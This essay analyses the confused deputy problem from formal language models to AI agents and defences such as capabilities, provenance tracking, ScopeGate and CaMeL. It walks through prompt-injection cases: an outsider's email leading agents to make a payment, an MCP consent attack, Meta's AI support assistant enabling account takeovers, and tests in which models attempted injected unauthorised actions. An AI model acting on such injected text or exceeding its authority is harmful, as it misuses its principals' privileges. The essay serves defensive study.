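Their small programming language has memory locations, each with an owner, and ranks the owners by trust. A program is a sequence of commands. Each command runs with a certain rank and may write to a location only if that rank is at least as high as the owner's. One slot in the sequence is blank, and the adversary can fill it with any code, which then runs with the adversary's low rank. The adversary wants to change certain locations, called protected locations here.

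A program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for every protected location, the adversary's code makes no difference to the value that ends up there or the adversary could have written that value there directly. In the first case nobody has attacked the location, and in the second the adversary didn't need a deputy.

In symbols, let E be the program with the blank slot and E[a] the same program with the adversary's code a in the slot. Every run starts from the same memory, H. Write E[a](r) for the value in location r when E[a] finishes, and write c(r) for the value there when some code c runs alone with the adversary's rank. Then E is free of confused deputy attacks if, for every a for which E[a] finishes and every protected location r, at least one of these holds:

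1. E[a](r) = E[b](r) for every adversary code b for which E[b] finishes.
2. There is some adversary code c for which c(r) = E[a](r).

Neither line mentions names, lists or capabilities, so the definition applies to any kind of system. It also covers only runs that finish. A system that halts the program just before the dangerous write therefore passes, even though an adversary may be able to stop the service at will.

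### Four small programs

In each of these four examples from the paper, the adversary's code runs first and a deputy with the highest rank runs after it.

The compiler, acting as the deputy, reads a source program from one location and a reference to the output file from another, and the caller fills in both. Under access-control rules, the adversary can supply a reference to a protected location, and the compiler will write the compiled program there. The program has a confused deputy because the adversary's choice of source program changes what the compiler writes to a location the adversary couldn't write to itself. Under capability rules, the adversary's code can obtain only references it has the right to write through. It could have written to those locations directly, so the attack fails.

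In one example, a deputy copies whatever is in location s to location p. The adversary may write to s but not to p. If it puts 42 in s, p ends up containing 42, so the adversary controls the value in p. This is a confused deputy attack because no code with the adversary's rank could write to p itself. The capability rules don't prevent it, because the adversary wrote only to a location that it may write to, and the deputy used only its own reference to p. Rajani and colleagues suggest that the example could model SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a website becomes part of a command to the site's database.

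The deputy branches on a flag that the adversary can set. If the flag is true, the deputy writes 41 to p, and otherwise it writes 42. The adversary sets the flag to true, so p ends up with 41. The adversary only picks between two constants in the deputy's own code and doesn't supply either number.

Suppose the adversary may write to locations s and t, and t contains a reference to p before the program starts. The deputy reads a value from s and writes it to the location that t refers to. The capability rules prevent the adversary from reading the reference out of t and using it. However, the adversary can put 42 in s and leave t alone, and the deputy will write 42 to p.

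In the compiler example, the deputy gets the reference from the adversary, which Rajani and colleagues call explicit designation. In the copying, branching and stored-reference programs, the deputy already has the reference in its code or in memory, and the adversary influences what happens to the thing it refers to. They call this implicit designation. Capabilities stop attacks by explicit designation because an adversary can't hand over a reference it doesn't have. In an attack by implicit designation, the adversary hands over a number or a flag, which capability rules don't restrict.

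### When capabilities are enough

Capabilities do stop every attack under the conditions of the paper's Theorem 4. The deputy's code and the initial memory must contain no reference to a protected location that the adversary couldn't write to itself. The deputy could then get such a reference only from the adversary, and the capability rules prevent the adversary from ever having one. So nobody writes to those locations during the run, and their final values can't depend on the adversary.

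The guarantee therefore holds because the deputy never accesses anything the adversary couldn't access without it. Tymshare's compiler fails the conditions because it holds a permanent capability to the statistics file, and a bank's server that can change account balances would fail them too. Rajani and colleagues call the conditions "extremely strong" and acknowledge that these conditions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

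Part of the trouble is that the definition also counts influence that everybody wants as an attack. In the paper's fuller version of the compiler example, the compiler charges each caller by the size of the source file and writes the amount to a billing file. A caller who submits a longer program changes the bill, as he should. But he can't write to the billing file directly, so the definition counts this as a confused deputy attack.

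Their remedy is endorsement, in which a programmer marks part of the deputy's code to show that it is meant to accept influence. The revised definition skips the marked parts and applies the original test to each unbroken run of unmarked commands. Theorem 4 makes the same exception. In the compiler, the programmer endorses the command that computes the bill. The program still fails the test, but now for the right reason, which is that the unmarked commands let the caller choose any output file.

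The revised definition doesn't test whether the endorsed code should have been endorsed. If the billing function returned zero for files of a certain length, a caller who discovered this could compile for free, and the program could still count as free of confused deputy attacks. A reviewer still has to examine the endorsed code, but endorsement separates the deliberate cases from the accidental ones and keeps the list of places to examine short.

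### Labelling data with its sources

Since the adversary works through data, Rajani and colleagues turned to provenance tracking, which labels data with the parties that influenced it and checks those labels before a program uses the data. They describe two versions, both of which add labels to ordinary access-control rules.

In the simpler version, called explicit-only, every value carries a label that ranks no higher than the owner of any location the program read to compute it. A constant in the program's own code gets the highest label. When a program writes to a location r, the system checks the label on the value and the label on the reference to r, and halts the program unless both rank at least as high as r's owner:

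ℓ(reference) ⊓ ℓ(value) ≥ owner(r)

The symbol ⊓ means the lower of two labels, or the highest label below both if neither is lower than the other. Endorsed code skips this check, though it still needs the right to write to r.

This stops the copying attack, because the 42 that the deputy reads from s carries the adversary's label. It also stops the attack through the stored reference, since the deputy read that reference from a location the adversary may write to. But it doesn't stop the attack through the branch. The numbers 41 and 42 are constants with the highest label, and the flag's low label no longer matters once the program has chosen which number to write.

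Full provenance tracking closes this gap with one more label, for the current point in the program. When the program enters a branch or a loop, the system lowers this label to take account of whatever data decided the matter, and it restores the old label on the way out. Each write must then satisfy

ℓ(reference) ⊓ ℓ(value) ⊓ ℓ(current point) ≥ owner(r)

In the branch example, the adversary's flag lowers the label for the current point in the program, so the deputy can't write either number to p. Rajani and colleagues proved that, for any deputy code and starting memory, full tracking stops every attack their definition covers, except influence through endorsed code.

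| What the deputy does | Access control | Capabilities | Explicit-only tracking | Full tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes to an output file that the adversary chooses | attack works | attack fails | attack fails | attack fails |
| Copies the adversary's value to p | attack works | attack works | attack fails | attack fails |
| Writes 41 or 42 depending on the adversary's flag | attack works | attack works | attack works | attack fails |
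| Follows a reference already in memory | attack works | attack works | attack fails | attack fails |

Both kinds of tracking slow a program down, but full tracking slows it far more because the system has to follow every decision the program makes. The faster kind gives a weaker guarantee. Its proof still requires that the deputy's code contain no references to the protected locations, although memory that the adversary can write to may now contain them.

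Tracking also stops programs that are in no danger. Full tracking halts the branching program even when no adversary is present, simply because a less trusted flag decides a more trusted value. Both versions halt a program that copies a value from a less trusted location to a more trusted one, again with no adversary anywhere. (Capability rules have false alarms of their own. If a deputy always writes the constant 1 to p, no adversary can affect the result, yet the rules halt the whole program if the adversary's code so much as computes a reference to p.)

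The false alarms arise because full tracking enforces a stricter property, information-flow integrity, under which nothing untrusted may influence anything trusted. This property rules out confused deputies, but it also rules out some programs that have none. It suits deputies poorly, because their job is to respond to parties with fewer rights than they have. Programmers would have to endorse much of what a deputy does for those parties, and each endorsement turns off the check at a point where a requester has some influence.

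### Is this only a failure to check input?

A defender of capabilities could reply that these surviving attacks aren't confused deputies. In Karp's view, what matters is who designates the resource, and in the copying and branching programs the deputy designates p itself. The programmer merely forgot to check the input, a common mistake with its own remedies. Besides, if the term covered every harmful influence, it would cover nearly everything. MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses lists the confused deputy as *CWE-441* and notes that the fault is arguably fundamental to most vulnerabilities that need an active attacker. In SQL injection, for example, the attacker exploits a program's existing right to use the database.

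Current definitions of a confused deputy attack differ. *Type-Confusion Security*, a 2026 preprint on a programming language whose type checker rules out such attacks, uses a narrow one. Every function in the language declares how trusted its callers must be, and an attack happens when an attacker calls a trusted function from a less trusted context than the function allows. Under this definition, a permitted call is not an attack, whatever the caller passes along.

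*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a much wider definition with four conditions: a user lacks some privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. This covers implicit designation, but taken literally it covers too much. Tymshare's compiler met all four conditions every time it recorded statistics for a user, which is what Hardy and his colleagues built it to do. Any definition based on consequences needs something like endorsement to distinguish a misused deputy from one doing its job.

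Extending the term "confused deputy" to the attacks that still work when everyone uses capabilities is a matter of convenience. In Mark Miller's classification, the confused deputy is one of many kinds of excess authority, so someone who prefers a strict definition could put these attacks under another kind and still accept that they work.

The claim that input checking would fix these attacks is strongest for SQL injection, where a visitor's text does damage because the database reads part of it as a command. A program can keep text and commands apart without any information about the visitor. The claim is weakest for the branch, where both values of the flag are valid and the programmer intended both outcomes. Inspecting the flag won't reveal a problem, because the problem is that the wrong party set it. Inspecting the name (SYSX)BILL would not have helped either, because it was a valid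 file name when an administrator typed it. So some of these attacks are ordinary input bugs, as the objection says, but for the others the deputy needs information about where its input came from, which Hardy's compiler lacked.

People who file real flaws sometimes use both descriptions. A 2026 record in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* covers a flaw in software that connects Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data, to the data company Snowflake. Someone with a Spark session could insert SQL commands into the connector's settings, and the connector ran them with the cluster administrator's credentials. The record lists this as both SQL injection and a confused deputy. The first label suggests stopping the settings from carrying commands, and the second suggests making the connector run each user's commands with that user's own credentials. The second repair would still limit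 the damage if the first missed something.

Gallo (2026), in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis*, tries to do without the distinction between explicit and implicit designation. This preprint, which builds on *Proof-of-Continuity*, treats a run of a program as a web of events in which each event carries a set of rights. An ordinary step from one event to the next may keep those rights or reduce them, but never add to them. Where several events jointly cause another, the new event gets at most the rights they all share. If a request q leads to an effect e through ordinary steps alone, then

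C(e) ⊆ C(q)

where C stands for the rights an event carries. The effect can't use a right that the request didn't have, and it makes no difference whether the request worked through a file name, a number, a flag or a reference that somebody stored last year.

The proof takes only a few lines, and the result depends mostly on its premises. The system's record must include every route by which a request can cause an effect, and Gallo leaves that to whoever builds the system. Full provenance tracking can provide some of the evidence. Any step in which a deputy adds its own rights must also be recorded as an explicitly authorised exception. The compiler would need such an exception to write its statistics, which raises the same question as endorsement about who decides which exceptions are safe.

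### How far the influence can reach

Rajani and colleagues' test gives a yes or no for each program, but someone deciding whether to connect one program to another usually wants to know how much a requester could cause at worst. In their paper on access control, Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to put a limit on this, one of which needs far more knowledge than the other.

The simpler limit comes from the reference graph, which has a point for each program and resource and an arrow for each reference one holds to another. Messages travel only along these arrows, so if no chain of them leads from the user to a file, and none can form later, the user can't affect the file. Miller and Shapiro call this an arrangement-only bound because it is worked out only from how permissions are arranged. Like seL4's proofs, it doesn't cover timing channels.

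It isn't always possible to work out which arrows could form later. Miller and Shapiro note that a 1976 paper by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed how easily a designer can choose rules for changing permissions under which no procedure can always give the answer. But researchers have shown that such a procedure exists for at least three protection systems.

In the reference graph for Rice's arrangement, arrows run from the user to the compiler, from the compiler to the small log-writing program, and from there to the log. Judging by the graph alone, the user might be able to write anything in the log or erase it. But suppose the log writer can only add a line at the end with the name of a language feature and a count. Then nobody can erase old entries through the compiler, even if the compiler is malicious. Miller and Shapiro call this a partially behavioural bound, because the analyst has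 to know how some of the programs behave but not all. An analyst who also trusts the compiler to count honestly can conclude that a user affects the log only through the programs he really compiles. The user can still distort the statistics, and a tighter limit would require different behaviour, such as counting each user once a day.

By Miller and Shapiro's account, formal work on security used only the arrangement of permissions for some 30 years, which amounts to assuming that every program is hostile. This is safe, but it led researchers to "prove" that capability systems couldn't enforce policies that programmers had already built in them, such as revocation (taking back access). If Alice gives Bob a reference to a file, she can't remove it from his program. But she can instead give him a reference to a small forwarding program, which passes his requests on to the file until she tells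 it to stop. Bob's permission to use the forwarder and the forwarder's permission to use the file may both remain afterwards, so researchers can tell that Bob has lost access only if they know how the forwarder behaves.

This is why Mark Miller complained, in the thread that Nicol began, that even specialists wrongly describe authority as a matter of reachability, which sets only its outer limit. Rob Meijer offered an everyday example, which Miller praised. If you lend a friend your car, he gains the authority to drive his pregnant wife to hospital, as you intended, but also the authority to drive it into a canal, because you can't lend him a car that only makes the trips you intend.

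Later work has tried to make these ideas precise enough for proofs. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble, Miller and colleagues, 2016) proposed definitions of permission and authority for a small object-oriented language. It classifies the limits as current, eventual, topological and behavioural. Current limits concern what a party can do now, and eventual limits concern what it might become able to do. Topological limits come from the shape of the reference graph, while behavioural limits also use knowledge of how the programs act.

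Language designers have also tried to spare people from reading every program in the chain. *A Capability-Based Module System for Authority Control* (2017) treats each module, a self-contained part of a program, as a capability. A developer can see what a module may do from the capabilities it receives. The paper's formal definition of authority is not transitive, so a module that holds a restricted wrapper doesn't automatically count as having all the power of what it wraps. A compiler that holds only the log writer would not count as having free use of the log. Aldrich (2021), in *authority question*, described a related method to the same mailing list. The language tracks which actions each function could perform, overestimating so that none is left out. A machine can check the resulting limit on behaviour, but that limit is looser than one a careful reader might reach.

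Behavioural limits hold only while the intermediary's behaviour stays the same. If somebody adds a "clear" command to the log writer, every program upstream may gain the power to wipe the log, even though the reference graph has not changed. A reviewer can also rely on these limits only if somebody can establish how the intermediary behaves. With a forty-line log writer, the reviewer can read the code and work out what it will do with any request. But when nobody can predict an intermediary's responses, the reference graph provides the only dependable limit, and the reviewer has to assume that a requester can cause anything the intermediary is able to do.

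## Does the problem return when an AI system asks other software to act?

A language model that holds credentials is an unpredictable intermediary, and the confused deputy problem can arise in two ways. An AI agent may have broad privileges and use them for someone who lacks them, such as a user or the writer of a document, which makes the agent the deputy. Or the agent may have few privileges and send requests to a tool, a server or another agent that has more, which makes the agent the requester and the other program the deputy. Both can happen in one task, but different fixes work for each.

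### When the agent is the deputy

An employee who has logged in to a company's AI assistant types "show me all employee salaries". He has no permission to open the personnel database. The assistant does, because it also handles administrative jobs, and if it runs the query he gets the salaries without breaking into anything. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, use this example to define a confused deputy attack on an agent. They write the permissions as a set R of pairs, where (a, b) in R means that a may access b. An action that accesses some target is an attack when

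(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

A system that knows which user is asking can easily check this condition. Taken literally, though, the condition also covers harmless cases, such as a scheduling assistant that looks at a colleague's private calendar and replies only "free at three". As with the compiler that bills its callers, somebody has to specify which uses of the extra privilege are intended.

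The condition also misses the case of Bob's report, in which Alice has every permission the agent needs and the party without permission is whoever wrote the document. Siu and colleagues classify this separately as indirect prompt injection, which occurs when an agent follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. They need both conditions because users often want an agent to follow a document. A recipe that says to bake at 350°F contains an instruction from an unauthenticated source, but following it serves the user's task. An email that tells a summarising agent to send all the customer data to an outside address meets both conditions.

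One of their examples shows how hard it is to draw this line. A user asks an agent to order the ingredients for dinner, and the recipe page contains the text "use payment method ending in 9876". They call this a violation, because a website has chosen which of the user's cards to charge. But the formula that combines their conditions allows an outsider's instruction whenever the action serves the task, and paying does serve the task, so the formula allows what they call a violation. A working test would have to check each detail of the order separately, since the website may choose the ingredients but not the card.

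Any such test also requires identifying which piece of text the model acted on. Siu and colleagues treat this as an "oracle", a statement of the information a perfect checker would need, and they accept that real defences can only approximate it.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone can build a separation between commands and other text into the model itself. In December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that people with web security experience often misjudge prompt injection because it looks like SQL injection. A programmer can keep a database's commands apart from a visitor's text, but a language model only predicts the next fragment from all the text so far. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In his view, programmers can repair an ordinary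 confused deputy but can only limit the damage a language model does.

Tymshare's hat-switching call, which let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, worked because the compiler's programmers could always tell the user's debugging file from the statistics file. A similar call would help a language model much less, because a hostile document could influence which authority the model chose.

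David C advises designers to assume that anyone who can get text in front of the model has direct access to every tool the model can call. He also recommends a rule from a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to those of that party. An agent that reads email from strangers would then have no privileged tools. This rule is as strict as Gallo's similar condition that an effect may not use a right the request didn't have. An assistant limited to what a stranger may do can summarise the stranger's email, but it can't file the email or add a meeting mentioned in it to the calendar.

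### When the agent asks another program

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, trace a request through a chain of agents:

1. A user asks an agent, the orchestrator, to summarise the invoices in an inbox. The task requires reading and nothing else.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains text written by an outsider.
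3. The text asks for something more, such as a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, without passing on the read-only limit.
5. The finance agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential, and the tool makes the payment.
6. The payment service checks who is calling and finds a genuine caller. Nothing in the call shows that it began with an outsider's email.

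The read-only limit, which until then existed only in the meaning of the user's words, is lost at step 4. The orchestrator had already departed from the user's request, but in this example it can do damage only through the finance agent. The finance agent can make payments and has no record of the limit, and every program after it works as designed. *ACLs Don't* described the same loss in ordinary software.

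The orchestrator and the finance agent are both deputies here. The orchestrator acts for the author of the email, and the finance agent acts for the orchestrator. The finance agent is easier to repair, because the repair doesn't depend on how the orchestrator interprets text. If the finance agent could act only with a credential from the orchestrator, and that credential allowed only reading, step 5 would fail whatever either model produced. Adding the words "read only" to the message would be a much weaker protection, since the finance agent may be a language model too.

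Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside software. The AI application is a client that connects to a program called an MCP server, which offers the tools. According to *Authorization Security Considerations*, part of the protocol's July 2026 specification, attackers can exploit an MCP server as a confused deputy when it connects clients to another company's service.

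The companion guide, the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, explains how. Suppose the server connects its clients to a calendar company and uses the same ID there for every client. The first time Alice connects, the calendar company asks for her consent and records it in a cookie in her browser. An attacker then registers a client with the server, gives his own web address as the destination for the result, and emails Alice a link. When she clicks it, her browser presents the cookie. The calendar company recognises the ID she has already approved and doesn't ask for her consent again. A code goes to the attacker's address, and he exchanges it for an access token that lets him use Alice's calendar as if he were Alice.

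Alice agreed to one client, but the cookie records only the server's ID, which all clients share. This is the same attack as the forged web request, and it involves no language model, even though the software serves AI systems. The guide requires the server to ask for consent separately for each client, on a page that shows the client's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the token. The July version also deprecates the registration feature that the attack uses, but servers that still support it remain exposed.

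MCP also restricts how servers use references to stored data. A server that needs to remember something between requests, such as a shopping cart, gives the client a handle, a string that the client later sends back as an ordinary tool argument. Under the guide, servers must not accept possession of a handle as proof of identity, and should check that the cart belongs to the user who is asking. This rules out using the handle as a password-style capability, which would let anyone holding the string use the cart. The rule seems wise when the string passes through a model's text, because an injected instruction could get the model to repeat the string to somebody else.

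### Password resets for strangers

On 31 May 2026, Meta discovered that strangers were taking over Instagram accounts with the help of its AI support assistant. Krebs on Security (2026) described a video, released by pro-Iran hackers, that claimed to show the method. In the video, the attacker used a VPN to appear to be near the target's home town, requested a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant. He told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and he used the code to reset the password.

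Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, states that the support tool worked as intended and attributes the failure to a bug in "a separate code path." Because of the bug, the system did not properly check that the email address a person supplied matched the one on the account. It sent the reset link to the supplied address when it should have rejected the request. The attacker could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

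Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people as affected and dates the breach to 17 April, about six weeks before Meta discovered it. In the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its count of 37 users in that state an upper bound, because some people who reset their passwords this way may have owned the accounts. *The New York Times*, as cited by Android Authority, reported a higher figure of around 34,000 users affected, of whom roughly 20,000 had their accounts compromised.

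The attackers had no permission to reset these passwords, but Meta's recovery system did. They didn't need prompt injection or clever wording. From the video, the assistant appears to be the deputy. By Meta's account, the assistant was the requester and the recovery code was the deputy. Meta has an obvious interest in saying that its AI product worked, but its planned repair makes sense on either account. Before relaunching the tool, Meta promises to make the recovery code compare the address with the account's records before starting any reset. That check would work even if someone persuaded the assistant to make a request it shouldn't.

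Meta shut the tool down on the day it found the problem and cancelled the outstanding reset links.

### What agent frameworks check before a tool runs

The standard building blocks for agents also leave the kind of check Meta was missing to whoever uses them. For *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), the independent security researcher Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three such frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He checked whether each framework compares the actual values in a model's tool call with a policy, and refuses by default, before running the tool.

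None of them did so without extra work by the developer. All three have what Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gates, which are lists of the tools that the model may call. This is yet another sense of "capability". They may also check that the arguments have the right form, but an attacker's account number has the same form as anybody else's. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of permitted actions and the limits on the customer's key, then forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies. Developers can add their own checks or require human approval. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's remote server or attack any live service, and he presents the results as unsafe defaults rather than as vulnerabilities.

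To show the effect, he gave LangChain a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. The framework ran it against a mock merchant system and the account changed. He then sent the identical call through ScopeGate, a program of his own that sits between the model and the tools, and ScopeGate refused it. It applies these rules in order:

- The tool must be on the operator's list.
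- Restricted arguments, such as the destination account, must have one of the values that the operator has approved.
- An amount of money must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
- An action with side effects must, where the policy requires it, carry a key that prevents accidental repetition.
- ScopeGate refuses anything that fails a check or causes an error.

The lists must not come from the model at any stage, or the text that corrupted the call could corrupt the list as well.

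ScopeGate refused all 48 disguised calls that its author wrote to test it. The calls used tricks such as lookalike letters and malformed amounts. Writing them exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which had accepted the special value "not a number" as an amount because that value never counts as greater than the ceiling. He also had a language model, GLM-5.2, attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds, telling it each time why the last attempt had failed. The model made 29 unauthorised attempts and none succeeded. Ten legitimate calls all went through. These are small tests of his own program, and he says they don't prove that it can't be bypassed.

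A companion test of 27 models measured how often they attempt the kind of action such a gate would stop. In each trial, an injected instruction was disguised as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials and the 15 flagship models in 19%. Individual models varied widely, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never attempted it. How well the instruction is disguised matters a great deal. GLM-4.7 attempted the action in 28% of trials when the instruction was crude and in all of them when it fitted the task. Again, these results come from one author's set of attacks, run in a sandbox where no real harm could follow.

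ScopeGate addresses one of Hardy's complaints about checking names inside the compiler, since the operator can change the lists without changing the agent. Another of his complaints still applies, because the published procedure compares the account with a list without checking who prompted the request. If one agent served two merchants under one policy, both payout accounts would be on the list, and an email from the second merchant could redirect the first merchant's payouts to the second's account. The operator would need a separate policy for each merchant and a reliable way to pick the right one, much as vendors do with Amazon's external ID.

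### Passing on the user's identity, and only some of the user's permissions

A simple fix for the salary case is for the agent to query the database as the employee instead of as itself, so that the database rejects the query. Web services usually do this with OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one service to act for them at another. The authorized service receives an access token, which it presents to the other service. An extension called token exchange lets a service swap the token it received for one suited to the next service while keeping a record of the user it is acting for.

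The Model Context Protocol forbids a server from forwarding the token it receives to another service. Each token must be issued for one particular server, which must reject tokens issued for any other. To call another service, the server must get a separate token. If it forwarded the original, the second service might treat the token as already checked or log the wrong caller. The specification also recommends short-lived tokens, which are less useful if stolen.

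Knowing who the user is doesn't help with the invoices if the user is allowed to make payments. The AI system then acts on the outsider's text with the user's permissions, and every identity check succeeds. A token that carries only some of those permissions, such as reading one folder for the next ten minutes, would stop the payment. Surapani and colleagues want permissions to narrow like this at every step. They describe a type of token called a macaroon, which carries restrictions on where, when and by whom it may be used, so that an orchestrator can derive a narrower token for each agent it uses.

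A finance agent with only a read token couldn't use it to make a payment. But the protection fails if the agent also has a standing payment credential, as the Tymshare compiler had its license, because a payment service that accepts that credential won't require the narrow token. The standing credential therefore has to be removed. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applied the capability discipline all the way from the user to the tool.

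The other difficulty is deciding what the narrow token should allow. OAuth permissions are coarse, and one that lets an agent send email doesn't usually specify to whom or for what purpose. When a user writes "triage these tickets", somebody or something has to turn that goal into a list of permitted actions. If a language model does that after reading the tickets, an instruction hidden in a ticket can widen the list. Permitted actions can also cause harm in combination, such as reading a sensitive file and then sending an email.

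For these cases, Surapani and colleagues suggest a milder version of the rule that David C recommends. An agent that has read untrusted material can no longer write or send for the rest of the session unless something outside the model authorises it again. They would let the agent do low-risk reading using tokens with narrow permissions, but have it check with the user before making payments, deleting anything or messaging outsiders.

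Only 28% of organisations in a 2026 industry survey could trace what their AI agents did to a responsible person across all their systems.

### CaMeL and the origin of each value

The payment-card example showed the need for a test that treats each detail of an action separately. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system built on CaMeL, the design uses Simon Willison's idea of dividing the agent between two language models and adds an ordinary program, called an interpreter, that runs between them.

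Suppose a user asks the system to pay the latest invoice from a supplier. The privileged model receives only this request. It writes a plan, in a restricted form of Python, that fetches the supplier's newest email, extracts the amount and the account number, and passes them to the payment tool. The interpreter runs the plan and is the only component that can call tools. At the extraction step, it gives the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools and returns just the two values.

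If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider, nothing happens, because no line of the plan forwards anything and the quarantined model can't add one. A hostile email can still supply a different account number. To catch this, the interpreter tags every value, and before each tool call it runs a policy, a small Python function that checks the arguments and their tags. A policy for payments might require account numbers to come from the user's own supplier records. It would block this payment because the account number came from an email.

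*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which models agents of this type mathematically, points out that the interpreter, not the model, sets the tags, so no wording in an email can improve its tag. The tags can also protect secrets. If the user's notes are tagged private, any answer the quarantined model produces from them is private too, and a policy can keep that answer out of a message to an outsider.

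Despite CaMeL's name, these tags aren't capabilities in Hardy's sense, because they don't grant any authority. A tag records where a value came from, and a policy checks it before the interpreter uses its own privileges. CaMeL is therefore largely a form of provenance tracking. In its ordinary mode, it can miss an adversary's influence over which branch of a plan runs, the same gap that Rajani and colleagues found in the explicit-only version. For example, a plan might say to pay from the reserve account if the email is marked urgent and from the current account otherwise. The outsider who sends the email then picks the account, but the tags don't show this because both account numbers came from the user. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives a branching plan for which such tags are not enough. CaMeL's strict mode also tags values according to the decisions that led to them,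 which should close the gap but leads to more refusals.

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines ordinary office tasks with injected instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is far more secure than lighter defences, such as marking untrusted text or offering the model fewer tools, and completes only modestly fewer tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL and found that some injections succeeded when its policies were switched off. Switching them on blocked every attack, but CaMeL then completed far fewer tasks. The paper also reports that another system, RANDORI, outperforms CaMeL, so its findings need independent confirmation. Both papers can be right, because the drop in completed tasks depends heavily on which models write the plans and how strict the policies are.

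Two of the attacks that succeeded without policies came from a task in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a plan with a loop that could carry out any instruction in the file, with a branch for each tool. The plan did what the user wanted, but it also gave whoever wrote the file control over every tool. Separating the two models can't prevent this, because the user has chosen to have the agent follow the file. CaMeL's own evaluation had a similar case, in which a payment followed instructions in a document, and its designers place such cases outside the threats it is meant to stop. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that other systems of the same type leave much the same cases unsolved, and treats this as a limit of the whole approach.

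Chains of agents add another difficulty. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* considers an adversary who plants an instruction in a database, and the instruction can then pass from one agent to another. Tags protect the second agent only if they are passed along with the message. If the first agent's text arrives as a plain request, the second agent's privileged model will treat it as coming from a trusted user. The request's origin is lost, just as the read-only limit was lost on the way to the finance agent.

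When a policy refuses an action, CaMeL can ask the user whether to go ahead. This is reasonable for the supplier's invoice, because invoices normally state where to send the money, and a policy that always refused account numbers from emails would stop many legitimate payments. But a user who says yes gives the permission that the policy withheld, even though an outsider wrote the account number.

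## Is a person who acts on an AI's request a confused deputy?

A user who answers "yes" to CaMeL's prompt about the supplier's new account number is in much the same position as Tymshare's compiler. The same thing can happen without an agent, when an AI that can only write text recommends an action and a person carries it out. The AI is the requester and the person is the deputy. The person's accounts and position supply the privileges, such as a bank login, an administrator's password or the right to sign for a department.

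Writers on AI agents usually assign the roles the other way round, with the agent as the deputy. Surapani and colleagues rank the parties in five layers, with the human user at the top as the source of legitimate authority and the agents below acting on what the user delegated. Both assignments can be right for the same two parties. A manager who tells an AI assistant to sort out the overdue invoices delegates a task to it. When the assistant replies "please pay these four", it asks her to use her authority to make payments, which it lacks. Surapani and colleagues also use separate diagrams to show who passed authority to whom and where content came from. In this example, the manager passes authority to the assistant, and the assistant sends text back to her.

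Treating a person as a deputy is an analogy, because the theorems about confused deputies are about programs. Rajani and colleagues' test compares runs of a program from the same starting memory, and nobody can run a person twice from the same state of mind. Only the part about the AI itself carries over. If the AI holds no capability to the bank, it can't reach the bank directly, however clever it is. Whether it can reach the bank through a person is one of Miller and Shapiro's "maybes", and depends on how the person behaves.

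### A clerk who can pay and an AI that can't

Suppose an accounts clerk is authorised to pay any supplier up to 50,000 euros. An AI system reads the incoming invoices and emails and advises her, but it has no access to the bank. A paper supplier has sent an invoice for 8,400 euros.

A thief's convincing email might lead the AI to tell the clerk that the supplier has changed banks and to give the thief's account number as the new one. The clerk types it in and pays. As in the compiler story, this is an attack by explicit designation, in which the AI names the account and the clerk has the right to pay into it.

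Karp (2019), in *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability*, proposed a quick test. Alice calls Bob's service and tells it to use Carol's service. If Bob can't call Carol's service with Alice's permissions, he is open to the attack. The clerk can't pay with the AI's permissions, so by this test she is open to it too. Karp expected people to answer that Bob should log in to Carol's service as Alice, which Karp considered a gross violation of least privilege. Using the AI's permissions would also be pointless for the clerk, because the payment would never go through. The company employs her to use permissions the AI doesn't have.

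A capability could prevent payment to the wrong account if the company changed how it makes payments. Suppose the payment system no longer accepts typed account numbers. The purchasing department creates an unforgeable payment reference for each supplier it approves, which can be used to pay only one fixed account. Anyone who wants a supplier paid has to present that supplier's reference. The AI can pass on only the references it has received, and nobody has given it one for the thief's account, so the email about a new bank can't get the thief paid.

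This works only if the clerk gives up her general right to enter account numbers, because otherwise the AI can ask her to use it. Even then, somebody has to enter the new details when a supplier really does change banks. That person becomes the deputy, because they use their own access to act on a written request.

In *Confused deputy*, Karp (2026) asked a mailing list whether anyone had proved that the fault can't occur in a capability system, and William Leslie answered that it can. A deputy can put its own capabilities in a table and let the client choose one. A list of approved suppliers on the clerk's screen is such a table. If the AI writes "pay supplier 17" and the clerk selects that line, the AI has chosen who gets the money, using her capabilities. But the thief would have to be an approved supplier, which rules out almost everyone.

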